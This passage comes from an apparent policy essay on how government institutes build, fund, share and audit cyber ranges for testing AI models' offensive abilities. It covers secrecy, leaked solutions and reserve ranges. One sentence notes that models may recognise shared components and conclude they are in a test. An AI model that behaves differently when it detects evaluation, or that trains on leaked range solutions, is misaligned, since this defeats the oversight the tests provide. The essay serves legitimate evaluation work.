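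When a range is secret, outsiders have to take the evaluator's word. Readers could not have discovered the router error if AISI hadn't disclosed it. One compromise is to publish a cryptographic fingerprint of the range before testing starts, which is a short code that changes if anyone alters a file. When the evaluator later retires and releases the range, readers can confirm that it is the network the models faced.

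AISI can't retire Zero Energy yet, because it still expects to test other companies' models on it. Before a release, it would also have to make sure the records didn't reveal unrepaired flaws in commercial products. Until then, a few outside reviewers could inspect the range under a confidentiality agreement and report on its faults without revealing its contents.

### Existing divisions of labour

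A contract notice on Stotles, a website that tracks public procurement, shows how AISI has divided the work of building enterprise ranges. The supplier designs the network and the tasks to work with Inspect, AISI's testing software, and provides a solution to each task and a program that grades the attempts. AISI supplies the agent. The supplier must not try the tasks on any model whose use is logged, presumably so that no AI company ends up with a copy of them.

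The rule protects the tasks but makes their difficulty harder to judge. A supplier that can't use commercial models might still test a range with an open-weight model running on its own machines. The requirement for a solution is a bigger problem for ranges like Zero Energy, which have no planted route for the supplier to demonstrate. Contracts for those ranges could instead require human experts to attack the network for a fixed number of days and report everything they find, including faults in the boundary.

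AISI and CAISI divided the work of assessing Kimi K3 in July 2026. They didn't need to build a range because AISI already had one, The Last Ones. In AISI's summary of the joint finding, Kimi K3 trailed the leading closed US models in cyber ability. On The Last Ones, the average gap was more than 11 steps.

The two institutes had already evaluated an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release, under a 2024 agreement to test models jointly and share access and staff. Those tests depended on the developers' cooperation, but Kimi K3 is open-weight, so the institutes could have tested it even if Moonshot AI had objected.

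The two institutes' conclusions aren't independent, because any fault in The Last Ones would affect both. The finding also suited the United States, since it put a Chinese model behind American ones. Having a British partner reduces the concern about bias but doesn't remove it. Outsiders can download Kimi K3, but they can't repeat the test because the range is private. They could run the model on AgentCyberRange alongside some of the same US models. If Kimi K3 trailed there too, it would be much harder to dismiss the joint finding as a product of one range or one government's interests.

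Having two institutes also helps because one can publish if the other stops, and it is harder for either government to suppress a finding that both hold. According to ABC News, Congress began asking in August why the American centre had suddenly stopped releasing its reports.

The AgentCyberRange team did the first three jobs and left much of the checking to others. Its range configurations and testing software are on GitHub, and the complete dataset is on Hugging Face. The software verifies each claimed success against evidence from the target machines, so people who repeat the tests can at least apply the same standard. Nobody is responsible for deciding what follows from the scores, and no developer has promised to act on them.

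For closed models, it would be sensible for the national cyber agency to choose the threats from recent incidents and for specialist firms to build the networks under public contracts. A government institute would run the models, and developers would use their own ranges to test early versions that outsiders haven't seen. Someone who neither built nor ran the range would check the result. Universities could maintain an open range alongside the secret ones, since a large difference between their results would reveal either leaked solutions or a faulty network.

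### Mandates, budgets and audits

Neither AISI nor its American counterpart clearly has the authority to decide what follows from a test result. The day before AISI published the Zero Energy result, Prime Minister Andy Burnham asked AI companies to be transparent and offered them independent evaluation by the institute. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* doesn't mention a penalty for refusing. Burnham wants other countries to accept four principles, including that independent experts can check how developers manage risks. AISI is to publish details of new international standards before the next G20 meeting.

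*The UK's AI Security Institute* (Taylor, 2026) describes AISI as "treading a delicate path" while calls for regulation grow. Under the voluntary arrangement, developers have a reason to share their models because AISI can help them but can't punish them. If AISI could block a release, developers might hand over only what the law required. This is an argument for giving a separate regulator the final decision on releases, though developers would still know that AISI's findings could reach that regulator.

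The American centre, now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), is in a weaker position. ABC News reports that it receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of the budget of AISI, its British counterpart. It has no permanent leader. Two former officials say that its officials were recently asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that this could lead to softened or suppressed findings, while others hope that it will bring the centre more influence and money.

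Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that a House committee approved a bill in June to write the centre into law and authorise its funding. Such a law would make the centre harder to close, but it wouldn't protect its findings unless it also required their publication.

In the meantime, the White House is relying on auditors the developers hire. Leading AI companies signed a voluntary accord in September. iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci*, a Czech news report, says they have since promised to set up internal teams and hire external auditors by the end of 2026. An independent committee that will judge their compliance with the accord should meet by 31 January 2027.

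An auditor that starts on 31 December and needs five months to build a range would finish at the end of May. Until then it would have to buy an existing range, borrow one from a government or rely on the developer's own tests. Borrowing would give the auditor the most independence, but the government would have to share a secret range with a company that the developer pays.

Congress is considering three stronger proposals: the SAFE AI Act, the MONITOR Act and the FRONTIER Act. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares them. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department to set up an evaluation system, and would let the government block dangerous models. MONITOR would go furthest by requiring approval before each release. None would override stricter state laws, so a developer might also have to satisfy a state's own testing rules.

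All three were still proposals in early December. Even if one passes, somebody will have to build the tests. A regulator with legal power but no good ranges would have to either approve models on weak evidence or delay them until it had better evidence.

### Paying for a five-month build

Infobae reports AISI's warning that new ranges could become outdated before they are finished. Builders therefore have to design for future models. Suppose a range takes five months to build and should stay useful for another six. At AISI's estimated doubling time of 4.7 months, the length of tasks models can complete would grow about fivefold in those 11 months (2^(11/4.7) ≈ 5.1). The strongest recent models have exceeded that trend, so even planning for fivefold growth may not be enough.

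The number of teams an institute needs also depends on how long each range stays useful. To have a new range ready whenever an old one wears out, the institute must keep enough ranges under construction to equal the building time divided by the useful life. If a range takes five months to build and stays useful for six, one team is enough. If it stays useful for only two months, the institute needs two and a half teams, which in practice means three. Keeping those teams is harder if the institute funds one range at a time, because a contractor may move its specialists to other work between orders. A contract for several years would keep each team together.

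AISI hasn't published the cost of Zero Energy, but a rough estimate is $800,000, assuming eight people at $20,000 each per month for five months. Four such ranges a year would cost $3.2 million, about 4% of AISI's budget and 32% of CAISI's. The American centre also has to test for other dangers, such as help with biological weapons, so it could hardly afford them alone.

Running a finished range costs far less than building one, which favours sharing. Twelve median runs with GPT-6.2 Astra cost about $2,000 in tokens, or a four-hundredth of the assumed building cost. If four governments each built one range and lent it to the others, each would have four ranges for little more than the price of one. The UK has already offered AISI's expertise to other countries, and an international network of AI evaluators met in Seoul in July to agree on good practice. But every additional borrower is another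 place the tasks could leak from, so the partners would need common rules for storing the tasks and handling test records.

Builders can share components even when they can't share whole ranges. Login servers, simulated employees, monitoring systems and grading programs could all be public, as Inspect already is. The clues, the passwords and the layout of each network would stay secret. Shared components save time and let many people look for faults, but a fault that nobody notices would affect every range that uses them. Models may also learn to recognise the standard parts and conclude that they are in a test.

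An institute could also keep a reserve range that it uses only for occasional checks. If a model does much better on the main range than on a reserve of similar difficulty, it may have learned the main range from leaked material. A reserve needs maintenance, however, because software on an unused network falls behind on security updates. After a year, the range may represent a company that neglects security instead of a careful one.

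Mathur reports that AISI will reuse Zero Energy with two starting positions, which gives it two tests for much less than the price of two ranges. Builders could plan for this from the start by building the most secure version they can and making each protection easy to remove. With three removable protections, one network has eight versions. If every model fails against the full set, the evaluator can remove protections until a model succeeds, then track how many protections later models can overcome.
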